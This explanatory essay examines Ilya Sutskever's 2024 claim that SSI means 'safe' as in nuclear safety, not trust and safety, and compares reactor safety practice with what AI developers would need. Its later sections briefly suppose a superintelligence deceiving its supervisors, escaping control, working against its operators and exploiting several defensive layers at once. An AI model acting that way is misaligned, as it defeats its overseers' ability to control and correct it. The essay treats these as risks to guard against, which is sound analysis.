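# Ilya Sutskever's definition of "safe" AI: nuclear safety, not "trust and safety"

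## What Sutskever said in June 2024 and what the two terms mean

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial-intelligence company that the researcher Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its one stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, where "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all kinds of intellectual work. In an interview that Bloomberg published on the day of the launch, 19 June, Sutskever told the journalist Ashlee Vance, "By safe, we mean safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in ..."

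The sentence contrasts two fields. Nuclear safety is the engineering and regulation that prevent accidents at nuclear plants and limit their consequences. Trust and safety is the work online companies do to limit abuse, fraud and harmful content among their users. Its best-known part is content moderation, which means reviewing and removing what users post. The fields differ in how much damage is at stake and in how people try to prevent it. Sutskever did not say which difference he had in mind, and a company could meet his definition in one respect but not the other.

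### The launch of Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was already among the most prominent researchers in AI. In 2012 he worked with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton on AlexNet, a neural network that labelled images accurately enough to transform computer vision, as Hetzner recounts in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). He left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, according to TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*, and later served as its chief scientist. In July 2023 he also began co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on alignment for superintelligence, meaning how to make such a system pursue the aims and respect the limits its makers intend.

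In November 2023, Sutskever and three other board members removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, Sutskever publicly expressed regret and asked for Altman's return. *Why AI innovator Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to prioritize safety*, an article in CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, attributes the removal to his worry that OpenAI was investing too little in safety. Helen Toner, one of the other board members who removed Altman, has instead blamed a pattern of deception by Altman. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and promised details of a "very personally meaningful" project in due time. Jan Leike, the other leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within hours and accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

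The project was a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. In a short launch statement, it promised to treat "safety and capabilities in tandem, as technical problems", which engineering and scientific breakthroughs would solve. It would advance capabilities (what the system can do) as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without distraction from product cycles. A copy in the thread *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, has the three founders' names and the date 19 June. Sutskever's definition of "safe" and his mention of nuclear safety come from the interview; the statement contains neither.

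The wording of the interview's key sentence is not in doubt. Malik (2024), in *OpenAI Co-Founder Launches New Startup*, quoted it on the same day, and GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* and thezvi's newsletter *AI #69* quote it identically. Shorter versions, such as "nuclear safety, not trust and safety", are paraphrases. Renbarger (2024), in *A Superintelligent Startup...Perplexity's Tricky Web Crawlers*, kept nearly the whole sentence but dropped the opening "By safe", the words that make it a definition. Sutskever was explaining how SSI uses the word "safe". He was not claiming that trust and safety work is worthless, or that an AI company can do without it.

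### The two terms

"Trust and safety" comes from online commerce. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues identify the auction site eBay as a prominent early user of the phrase. In a 1999 press release, eBay introduced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which included customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Three years later, it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to spot fraud before payment. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe.

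Early trust and safety teams dealt with fraud, scams, phishing, spam, trolling and malware, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a chapter from the field's professional association, TSPA. Once social media arrived in the mid-2000s, the teams also began to write rules on what people may post and build tools to enforce them. Cryst and colleagues' list of research priorities includes spam, child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, harassment and disinformation.

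Content moderators usually work in an operations team, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*. That team may also handle quality checks, training and crisis response, and it often manages any outside firm the platform hires to moderate. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety. It adds that companies have recently been firing such staff and that the remaining work has shifted towards legal compliance.

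In much of this work, the product functions as its designers intended. Cryst and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a messaging app to threaten another person's family. The app delivers the message correctly, and the harm comes from what the message says. The company has to watch for misuse, judge it and respond, and it has to keep changing its responses because abusers keep changing their techniques.

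In nuclear safety, the danger comes from the plant itself, and an accident can happen without anyone intending harm. Electropedia's *nuclear safety* (2014), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, lists proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, all to protect workers, the public and the environment from radiation. The control of nuclear weapons is a separate subject, although GZERO Media's quip about keeping AI "away from our nukes" conflates the two. Sutskever almost certainly meant power plants, since he had already compared alignment with reactor safety in a talk transcribed in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*.

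### The rest of the passage

CTech gives the fullest account of the sentence's context. It reports that Sutskever said little about how SSI would define a safe system, but that he said the company would look for engineering breakthroughs that build safety into the AI itself, as opposed to protections applied to the technology as it runs. Such added protections are usually called guardrails, and one example is a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. CTech then gives the comparison with nuclear safety, followed by a minimum standard.

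thezvi quotes Sutskever as saying that, "at the most basic level", a safe system "will not harm humanity at a large scale". Beyond that minimum, he wanted it to be "a force for good", operating on some set of key values. He said the values the founders had been thinking about were "maybe" the ones that underpin liberal democracies, and he named liberty, democracy and freedom.

According to GZERO Media, Sutskever hoped the system would go beyond clever conversation and do harder work for people.

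Only CTech reports Sutskever acknowledging that the nuclear comparison may not be very reassuring, given disasters such as Chernobyl and Fukushima. Malik, GZERO Media and thezvi quote the main sentence without this concession, but that is weak evidence against it because each reproduces only part of the interview. A better reason for caution is that CTech paraphrases the remark and is inaccurate about other parts of the same interview. It writes "safe supercomputer" where the quoted words are "safe superintelligence", and changes "the past few hundred years" of liberal values to the last hundred. The remark about Chernobyl may have been the journalist's own. Without confirmation from Bloomberg's text, it can be cited only as CTech's report, not as a quotation.

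### The harm reading and the method reading

Sutskever's sentence can be read as a statement about which harms count. On this harm reading, SSI's "safe" refers to catastrophe, not to offensive or abusive content. The minimum standard supports this reading, because harm to "humanity at a large scale" excludes most of what a content moderator handles. So does the focus on superintelligence, which could do much worse than produce offensive content. The reading also fits Sutskever's known worries. ETCentric's *Sutskever Targets Safe Superintelligence with New Company* cites a New York Times report that he had grown concerned that AI could become dangerous and perhaps even destroy humanity.

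The harm reading depends on the most familiar image of each term, a meltdown for nuclear safety and a deleted post for trust and safety. The professional definitions are broader. Nuclear safety also covers the ordinary protection of workers, and trust and safety covers serious harms such as terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. But Sutskever was speaking to a journalist for a general audience, so he was probably relying on the familiar images.

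The sentence can also be about how a developer achieves safety. On this method reading, safety has to come from how the system is designed and trained, and guardrails around a finished model don't count as safety. The best evidence is that CTech's account puts the nuclear comparison right after the contrast between built-in safety and added protections, so a reader naturally takes it as an illustration of that contrast. The launch statement also fits, since it describes safety as a technical problem for engineers. However, Electropedia's definition of nuclear safety includes mitigating the consequences of accidents, which makes it an imperfect example of safety that comes entirely from the original design.

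The two readings can classify the same work in opposite ways. Suppose a company adds a filter to a finished chatbot to catch requests for help with making a biological weapon. The filter belongs with nuclear safety on the harm reading, because the harm is catastrophic, but with trust and safety on the method reading, because it is a guardrail. Training a model from the start never to produce racial slurs belongs with trust and safety on the harm reading and with nuclear safety on the method reading.

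Sutskever probably meant both, since his sentence comes between a remark about method and a remark about the scale of harm. A natural argument connects the two. A platform can tolerate a moderation system that misses some abusive posts, because staff can remove those posts later and improve the filter. After a catastrophe for humanity, there may be no chance to correct the failure, so a protection that works most of the time is not good enough. However, none of the accounts report him making this argument, and it does not show that built-in safety would be more reliable than a guardrail.

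SSI could also leave trust and safety out of its definition because it had no users. Sutskever told Vance that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Trust and safety teams deal with people who abuse a service or its other users. SSI had no service to moderate in 2024, so the exclusion made no practical difference. Once it gave outsiders access to a system, it would face the same fraud and harassment as other companies, whatever it meant by "safe".

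### What he left undefined

Malik called the sentence cryptic, and it gives developers little to work from. Sutskever gave no threshold for "a large scale", in deaths, money or anything else. He did not say whether humanity would count as harmed if it lost control of its affairs to an AI but nobody died. GZERO Media asked whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made up answers or deceived its users. Deception is hard to classify because the same underlying fault might lead a chatbot to mislead a customer, which is a matter for trust and safety, and a superintelligence to mislead its supervisors, which could be the start of a catastrophe.

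Sutskever's standard for safety was vague, and he named no technique for building safety in. thezvi could conclude only that SSI meant to treat safety as an engineering problem. Sutskever also didn't say who would judge the result. In the *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup* thread, one commenter wanted a panel of independent technical experts to review the plan before anyone built a dangerous system. Another comment asked how anyone would measure the promise to keep safety "ahead". As the launch statement is worded, the promise could mean doing the bare minimum that makes a product tolerable to society, or investing until independent experts agreed on a 90% chance of solving alignment for superintelligence before SSI built something dangerous.

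## How Sutskever and his company have used the definition, 2023 to 2026

Sutskever was comparing AI with a nuclear plant almost a year before he launched SSI. In July 2023, when he had just become co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, the venture capitalist Sven Strohband asked him what worried him most about AI safety. Sutskever was thinking of AI perhaps a decade away, so powerful that people would find it hard to imagine. Worrying about existing tools was "a very valid thing to do", he said, "but that's not where I allocate my concern."

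He then named three problems, according to the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. The first was alignment, which he called a scientific problem and compared to nuclear safety. People build a reactor because they want the energy, and they have to make sure it won't melt down in an earthquake or if someone tries to smash a truck into it.

The second problem was that humans have interests of their own, and if they control superintelligences, "who knows what's going to happen". He hoped that a superintelligence, which would understand reality better than humans do, could help solve the problems its own existence creates. The third problem would remain even if alignment were solved, nobody wanted to use AI destructively and everyone lived in abundance. Things would keep changing, because natural selection works on ideas and organisations as well as on living things.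 He said one answer might be for people to become part AI, mentioning the brain-implant company Neuralink, but added that he didn't know.

The interview makes the 2024 line look less dismissive. Sutskever had already granted that present-day harms deserve attention, and had set them aside because he worried more about more powerful systems. That supports the harm reading, in which "safe" refers to catastrophe. His two examples, an earthquake and a deliberate attack with a truck, fit the method reading better, because an engineer has to allow for both before they happen. But trust and safety teams also face deliberate attacks every day, so the presence of adversaries can't distinguish the two fields.

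In the 2023 interview, Sutskever used the reactor comparison only for alignment, the first of the three problems he listed. A superintelligence that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders would not count as a meltdown under that comparison, but it could still do enormous harm. A year later he used nuclear safety to explain the word "safe" as a whole, and added that a safe system would not harm humanity at a large scale. He may have widened the comparison to include misuse. If he had not, SSI's definition covers only one of the dangers he had listed.

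He had also connected the nuclear comparison with outside regulation. OpenAI had suggested that an international organisation could set standards for the most capable systems, and Sutskever told Strohband that regulation should aim mainly at that level. He said one could "maybe start looking at GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, but he was interested in something vastly more powerful. SSI's launch statement does not propose outside regulation.

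### A definition without a test

In September 2024, three months after the launch, Sutskever gave an interview that Reuters published as *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*. Reuters asked how SSI would decide what counts as safe AI. He answered that this would take "some significant research". He said that many people were trying to work out which steps and tests to apply as AI grows more powerful, and that it was "getting a little tricky". He did not want to claim definitive answers yet.

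A company can know what kind of failure it wants to rule out before it knows how to test for it, but a definition without a test is little help in deciding whether to release something. Reuters asked Sutskever whether SSI would release an AI as smart as humans before it had a superintelligence. He could have answered no, since he said elsewhere in the same interview that the first product would be the safe superintelligence. Instead he said that the question was whether the system was safe and a force for good, that it was difficult to offer a definitive plan, and that the choice "may not just be up to what we decide". By then, the promise to release nothing earlier was less firm than it had sounded in June.

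Another of his answers seems to conflict with the company's mission statement, in which Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promises that its safety "always remains ahead" of capabilities. He described SSI's research as a mountain and said that at the top, everything people know about AI would change once again and "the most important superintelligence safety work" would take place. If so, the most important safety work would come after the breakthrough in capabilities. Sutskever may only have meant that nobody can finish making a system safe before knowing how it works, which is reasonable. It is still hard to see how safety could be ahead in the meantime, unless SSI stopped increasing the system's capabilities until the safety work caught up.

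### A change of chief executive and a long interview

Daniel Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left on 29 June 2025 to join Meta. Sutskever took over, with Daniel Levy as president. In a message to staff and investors posted on SSI's *Updates* page (2025), Sutskever acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI and said that it meant to finish what it had started. He wrote that SSI had the computing power and the people it needed, "and we know what to do". He promised to keep building safe superintelligence but did not say how. The technical team continued to report to him, so Gross's departure probably did not change the research.

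Sutskever was more forthcoming on 25 November 2025, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Much of it concerns generalisation, or how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations. Sutskever argued that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", doing very well on hard tests but failing at ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

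One possible cause, he said, is that after initial training on huge amounts of text, developers train models further on tasks they choose themselves, and they may choose tasks that resemble the tests they want the models to do well on. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but is likely to have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

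Sutskever was explaining why AI had made less economic difference than its test scores suggested, but his argument also applies to safety. If training that resembles a test can produce good scores, a model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe in conditions the test left out. Built-in safety would require the model's good behaviour to carry over to situations its training did not cover, and by this account, current methods do not reliably achieve that.

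Patel titled one chapter of the conversation "SSI's model will learn from deployment", which implies that the model would still have things to learn when people began using it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 plan, since a superintelligence could also keep learning.

But a model that learns in use fits the nuclear comparison less well. It will probably make mistakes that its developers have to notice and correct, much as trust and safety teams do. This approach is acceptable only while the mistakes stay small.

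### Money and publications

SSI has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. It announced its first $1 billion in September 2024, from investors that included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and raised about $2 billion more in 2025. In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia had also invested.

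The largest deal came on 27 July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) and SSI jointly announced that NVIDIA had made a "substantial investment" and that its Vera Rubin systems would give SSI about ten times as much computing power. Bloomberg put the undisclosed sum at $5 billion, according to Verdict. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

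Published totals for SSI's fundraising differ. CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* reports that SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, which matches the two earlier rounds. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook of more than $7 billion raised and a $32 billion valuation. The higher total probably includes at least part of Nvidia's money. SSI has confirmed only the first $1 billion and that Nvidia invested.

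Despite this funding, the public has seen almost no work from SSI. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that the company had released no notable models or research papers. A month later, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 found no public research from the company's first two years and little on its website beyond the mission statement and a way to apply for jobs (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). At the end of 2025, the updates page had two entries, one on the first funding round and one on Gross's departure. SSI also does not appear to have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities an AI developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

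The company has described its research only in very general terms. The announcement with Nvidia describes two years of work on "a new research direction to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". The Decoder quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Neither phrase explains what would stop the system from causing a catastrophe.

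### The model that investors announced

In August 2026 SSI seemed about to release something, though the expectation came from investors and rumour, not from the company. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management holds a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that it planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer. 机器之心 connected the post with SSI because Casado's firm is an investor in the company, which makes the guess plausible but does not confirm it.

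Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the next day that Baker expected a launch by early the following week, and that Sutskever was saying nothing. Unnamed experts claimed in the article that the model could keep learning after training by updating its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, as it reads. In current models, the weights stay fixed during use. According to Globes, earlier attempts at this had made models lose information or safety restraints, and the experts believed SSI had solved that problem. But the article also says it is not at all certain that SSI has built a safer model.

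If the rumour is right, this kind of learning would make Sutskever's definition harder to meet. A model with fixed weights stays the same after its developer tests it, but a model that changes itself in use may be a different system a month later. It would have to stay safe through changes that its designers never saw.

The week Baker had named went by, and SSI appears not to have released a model by early December 2026. A launch this eagerly awaited would have drawn wide coverage, so the lack of any report is fairly good evidence that there was no launch, though it doesn't rule out private tests with selected users.

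SSI has therefore not publicly broken its 2024 promise. Its official description had not changed by July 2026. The announcement with Nvidia still calls it a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product". An ordinary language model, however good, would not fit that description. SSI could call such a model an early stage of a gradual release, but any company could present its current model as a step towards superintelligence, so the words "first product" would no longer rule anything out.

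Commercial pressure may be a factor. SSI promises in its mission statement that its business model will keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Globes reports an estimate that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It names no source, and SSI has not confirmed the report, but such pressure would be normal for a company that has taken billions of dollars and has no revenue.

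### Secrecy

SSI has decent reasons to keep quiet. Its rivals could use anything it published about making AI more capable, which would speed up the race it wants to avoid. Safety research may be no easier to share, since a method that makes a system follow its makers' intentions more reliably also makes it more useful. One commenter on the 2023 transcript went further and wrote that there is no way to separate the two. Sutskever told Reuters that no AI company was open-sourcing its main work, and that SSI would be no different. A company that offers no product also exposes no customers to harm, so it owes the public less explanation than one with millions of users.

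That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the catastrophe Sutskever worries about does not require customers. A sufficiently powerful system could cause it without being released, if its developers lost control of the system or someone stole it. With ten times the computing power, SSI may be able to build much stronger systems than before, and outsiders might not know.

Outsiders also cannot check the company's main claim, that safety is ahead of capabilities, because SSI has disclosed nothing about either. Nvidia did get "rare access" to the research, according to the announcement. But Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use and had reportedly been a shareholder for more than a year, and an investor looks for research that is worth money. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Nvidia examined whether the system was safe, as an independent inspector would at a nuclear plant.

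In 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that he hoped SSI could open-source some of its safety work, "perhaps not all of it, but certainly some". Two years later there was no sign that it had. SSI could publish what it would count as large-scale harm, which tests a system must pass before the company makes it stronger, and who has the authority to stop the work, all without revealing how it trains its models. Although commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold training methods, it doesn't justify withholding the standard by which the company means to judge its own success.

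## What nuclear safety would demand of an AI developer

Before a nuclear plant opens, its owner has to show a regulator which accidents the plant can withstand and what will happen if its protections fail. An AI developer who took Sutskever's comparison literally would have to do the same for its system. Some steps carry over to AI fairly well, but others require knowledge about superintelligence that nobody has yet.

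### How engineers make a reactor safe

Nuclear plant designers begin with a list of possible accidents. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives typical entries, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. Each entry represents a group of similar events, and the plant has to cope with the most demanding event in the group. Designers choose the entries using analysis and operating experience from nuclear plants and from industry generally.

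Nuclear engineers provide several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the next takes over. They call this defence in depth, and the IAEA's advisers divide it into five levels. First, good design and construction make faults rare. Second, control systems and inspections catch the faults that still occur. Third, emergency systems, such as back-up cooling, deal with the accidents the plant was designed to handle. Fourth, if something worse happens, staff use whatever equipment still works to limit the damage and protect the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. Fifth, the authorities outside the plant shelter or evacuate the public.

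The layers have to be independent. Suppose a plant has three layers, and each fails in one emergency in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in 1,000 involves a flood that disables all three, they will fail together at least that often, however good each layer is. The IAEA's advisers warned in 1996 that fires, floods and earthquakes could weaken several layers at once, and a tsunami did so at Fukushima in 2011.

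An American plant also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can operate, as the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2009) explains. The NRC reviews the site, the design, the plant's expected response to hypothetical accidents, the applicant's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. An independent advisory committee also reviews each application.

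American regulators licensed nuclear plants before they could calculate a plant's overall risk. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they at first relied on pessimistic assumptions and defence in depth, and had no method for calculating overall risk until 1975. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, with a similar limit for cancer. It also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark that damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The NRC does not use these figures as licensing requirements, because it considered the calculations too uncertain.

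### What one accident in 10,000 reactor-years means

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 440 reactors would have one such accident about every 23 years on average (10,000 ÷ 440). IAEA's *Age Distribution* listed 417 reactors in July 2026, which would make the interval about 24 years.

The historical record is worse than the benchmark. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate of one per 10,000, one would expect about 1.5. Four accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, includes the benchmark. If the benchmark rate were the true one, the chance of four or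 more accidents would be about 6%. The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the real risk was higher.

The result also depends on what one counts. Rose and Sweeting counted the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident because they had the same cause. They also stopped counting in the year of that accident, which makes the rate look high. The industry has since passed a total of 20,000 reactor-years without another major accident, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Four accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one per 5,000. But Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a core and finds ten in about 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900. On these counts, the worldwide record is two to five times worse than the American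 benchmark.

Core damage does not always cause a public disaster. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half of one reactor's core melted in 1979, but the containment held, and the World Nuclear Association reports no harm to health. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no such containment. The 1986 explosion and fire initially killed two people, radiation poisoning killed 28 more within three months, and the accident had significant wider effects on health and the environment. At Fukushima in Japan, the 2011 tsunami cut off cooling, three cores melted, and radioactive material escaped. The association attributes no deaths there to radiation.

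A society may accept a benchmark that implies one core melt every couple of decades, because later layers of protection can contain the melted core. It could not accept large-scale harm to humanity at that rate, and Sutskever said a safe system must avoid such harm. The NRC's guideline for large releases is a closer match for that kind of harm. With 417 reactors, it implies one release about every 2,400 years, and even that might be too often if a single AI catastrophe could be irreversible.

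### The same steps for a superintelligence

An AI developer can name broad kinds of accident. Someone might steal the model or use it to make a weapon, or the model might deceive its supervisors and escape their control. These are much vaguer than the accidents a nuclear designer plans for. An engineer can calculate how fast a broken pipe of a given size loses water and how soon the back-up cooling has to start. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a loss of control over a superintelligence. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment among its priorities for AI safety research.

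Reactor designers can also rely on known physics. In most reactors, the nuclear reaction slows when the core gets too hot. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in Idaho confirmed this kind of self-limiting behaviour by deliberately running experimental reactors until they were destroyed. AI developers know of no law that makes a system less dangerous as it becomes more capable. They can test weaker models to failure, but they have no theory for predicting which results will still hold for a superintelligence.

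Defence in depth is easier to copy. A developer can train a model to behave well, monitor what it does, restrict its access to other computers and prepare an emergency shutdown. Making these layers independent is harder, because an AI model that monitors another may share its blind spots if both come from similar training. Unlike an earthquake, a superintelligence could also look for weaknesses in the layers and exploit several at once. It might leave people little time to respond. The IAEA's advisers count on most severe reactor accidents developing slowly enough for staff to diagnose the fault and restore failed systems, but software can act in seconds.

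Estimating accident probabilities is the hardest step to reproduce. A developer would need about 30,000 accident-free years of operation to show from a clean record alone, with 95% confidence, that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years. Even the nuclear industry has not operated for that long. Its engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for those rates to be measured. A trained neural network has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and the IAEA's advisers already listed software reliability as difficult to assess this way.

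The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The AI accident that Sutskever seems to fear most, a superintelligence working against its operators, would resemble sabotage more than equipment failure, so it belongs to a category of risk that nuclear regulators did not try to quantify.

A regulator could issue licences without good probability estimates, as American regulators did for reactors for years, but it would still need a technical standard to apply. It would also have to act before training or internal use, because approval before release would come too late for a company like SSI, which plans to release nothing until it has a superintelligence.

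Defence in depth also complicates the method reading, in which "safe" means that safety is built in rather than added as guardrails. Back-up cooling and containment are added protections that don't make the reactor itself less likely to develop a fault. Some plants have also installed filtered vents to protect the containment in a severe accident. The NRC describes defence in depth as a way to deal with uncertainty. If so, AI developers need extra layers more than reactor designers do, because they understand their systems less well.

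Nuclear practice supports a weaker version of the method reading. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first because they consider it generally more effective and predictable than limiting damage afterwards. They also write that emergency measures "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". A developer who followed this rule would build in as much safety as possible and still add guardrails.

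### The critique from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that AI companies borrow the language of nuclear safety without accepting its obligations. Khlaaf (2023) wrote in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that laboratories making the comparison "must be willing to take the analogy to completion". Nuclear regulators check even the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. She pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licences for powerful future systems while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones.

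Khlaaf's argument challenges the harm reading, on which only catastrophes count. She argues that a company unable to prevent discrimination or disinformation today is poorly prepared to control something more dangerous. Her analogy is imperfect, since a racist answer from a chatbot is not a step towards human extinction in the way that a failed pump can be a step towards a meltdown. But like a more dangerous failure, a racist answer may show that the developer can't reliably control what the model does, which matters even when the immediate harm is small.

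The nuclear industry also learns from small failures. Rose and Sweeting estimate that the chance of an incident or accident per reactor-year fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, although a shorter list of incidents showed no clear trend. Sofia Guerra, who has written with Khlaaf on nuclear regulation, says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from what goes wrong. A company with no users has fewer failures to learn from.

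Khlaaf was less convincing when she wrote in 2023 that there was no scientific basis for saying when, or whether, AI as capable as humans would arrive. Progress since then has made it a weak reason to set catastrophic risks aside, but her engineering argument does not depend on that claim.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, develop the critique with military uses of AI in mind. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the established terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. Their main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The safety threshold is set first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google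 DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set the threshold.

They also criticise companies for promising that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining the words or giving a number. Sutskever's minimum standard has the same defect. By contrast, the strictest grade in a standard scale they reproduce allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

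The most important part of their argument is about who sets the threshold. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. American nuclear regulation has been less democratic than that. Congress left the meaning of "adequate protection" to the regulator, whose expert advisers drafted the first numerical goals. Still, a public agency made the decision. SSI has not said that anyone outside the company will decide what level of risk is acceptable.

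Khlaaf and Myers West go too far in treating alignment as separate from safety. Their own definition of safety includes preventing harm that arises from what a system is meant to do. An AI system that hurts people by pursuing an aim its makers didn't intend is also a hazard in the ordinary engineering sense. Their claim that no one can establish safety without specifying a use and setting is more defensible. A superintelligence would be useful because it could do almost anything, so specifying its use and setting may be the hardest requirement for SSI to meet.

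Nuclear standards can weaken too, so a company that promised to match nuclear safety would need to say which rules it meant. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* criticises the US government for fast-tracking nuclear projects to power AI data centres.

### Safety cases and safety by design

Supporters of safety cases can reply that AI companies should use them properly rather than abandon them. A developer could claim that a particular model, offered through a particular service, cannot give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. It would support the claim with test results, and reviewers would look for gaps in the argument. This approach does not require a complete list of AI accidents or decades of failure data. But it works best when the model is too weak to cause the harm, and a superintelligence would by definition be capable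 of causing a great deal of harm.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, is one attempt by engineers to make broader arguments about AI safety easier to check. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge it but object that it gives no concrete thresholds and lets "AI advisors" judge what risk is acceptable. A regulator could fix both problems by setting the threshold itself, but it would still need evidence that the system met that threshold.

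The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, a nonprofit launched in 2026, wants to produce stronger evidence of safety. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. They want developers to specify safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

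They take cryptography as their model. People once designed codes by trial and error, and others kept breaking them. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker must be unable to do, then prove that a method prevents it under stated mathematical assumptions. In one respect this approach suits superintelligence better than reactor safety does, because cryptographers plan for an intelligent opponent. They also don't need a long record of accidents to estimate how often a method will fail.

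RESI's programme is the most direct attempt to make the method reading work, but it is still mainly a plan, and the institute has not yet chosen its working groups' topics. "No one can read this message without the key" is also much easier to define than "this system will not harm humanity". RESI may be able to prove narrower properties, such as limits on what a system can access, and its founders plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. They describe their work as a complement to testing, control and safeguards for existing models, which is consistent with defence in depth.

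### Reactors and nuclear weapons

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are about weapons, and criticism of them does not necessarily apply to Sutskever's. The World Nuclear Association distinguishes safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with theft and sabotage, and safeguards, which deal with governments that might turn civilian technology into weapons. A commercial power reactor can melt down, but it cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its fuel is not enriched enough.

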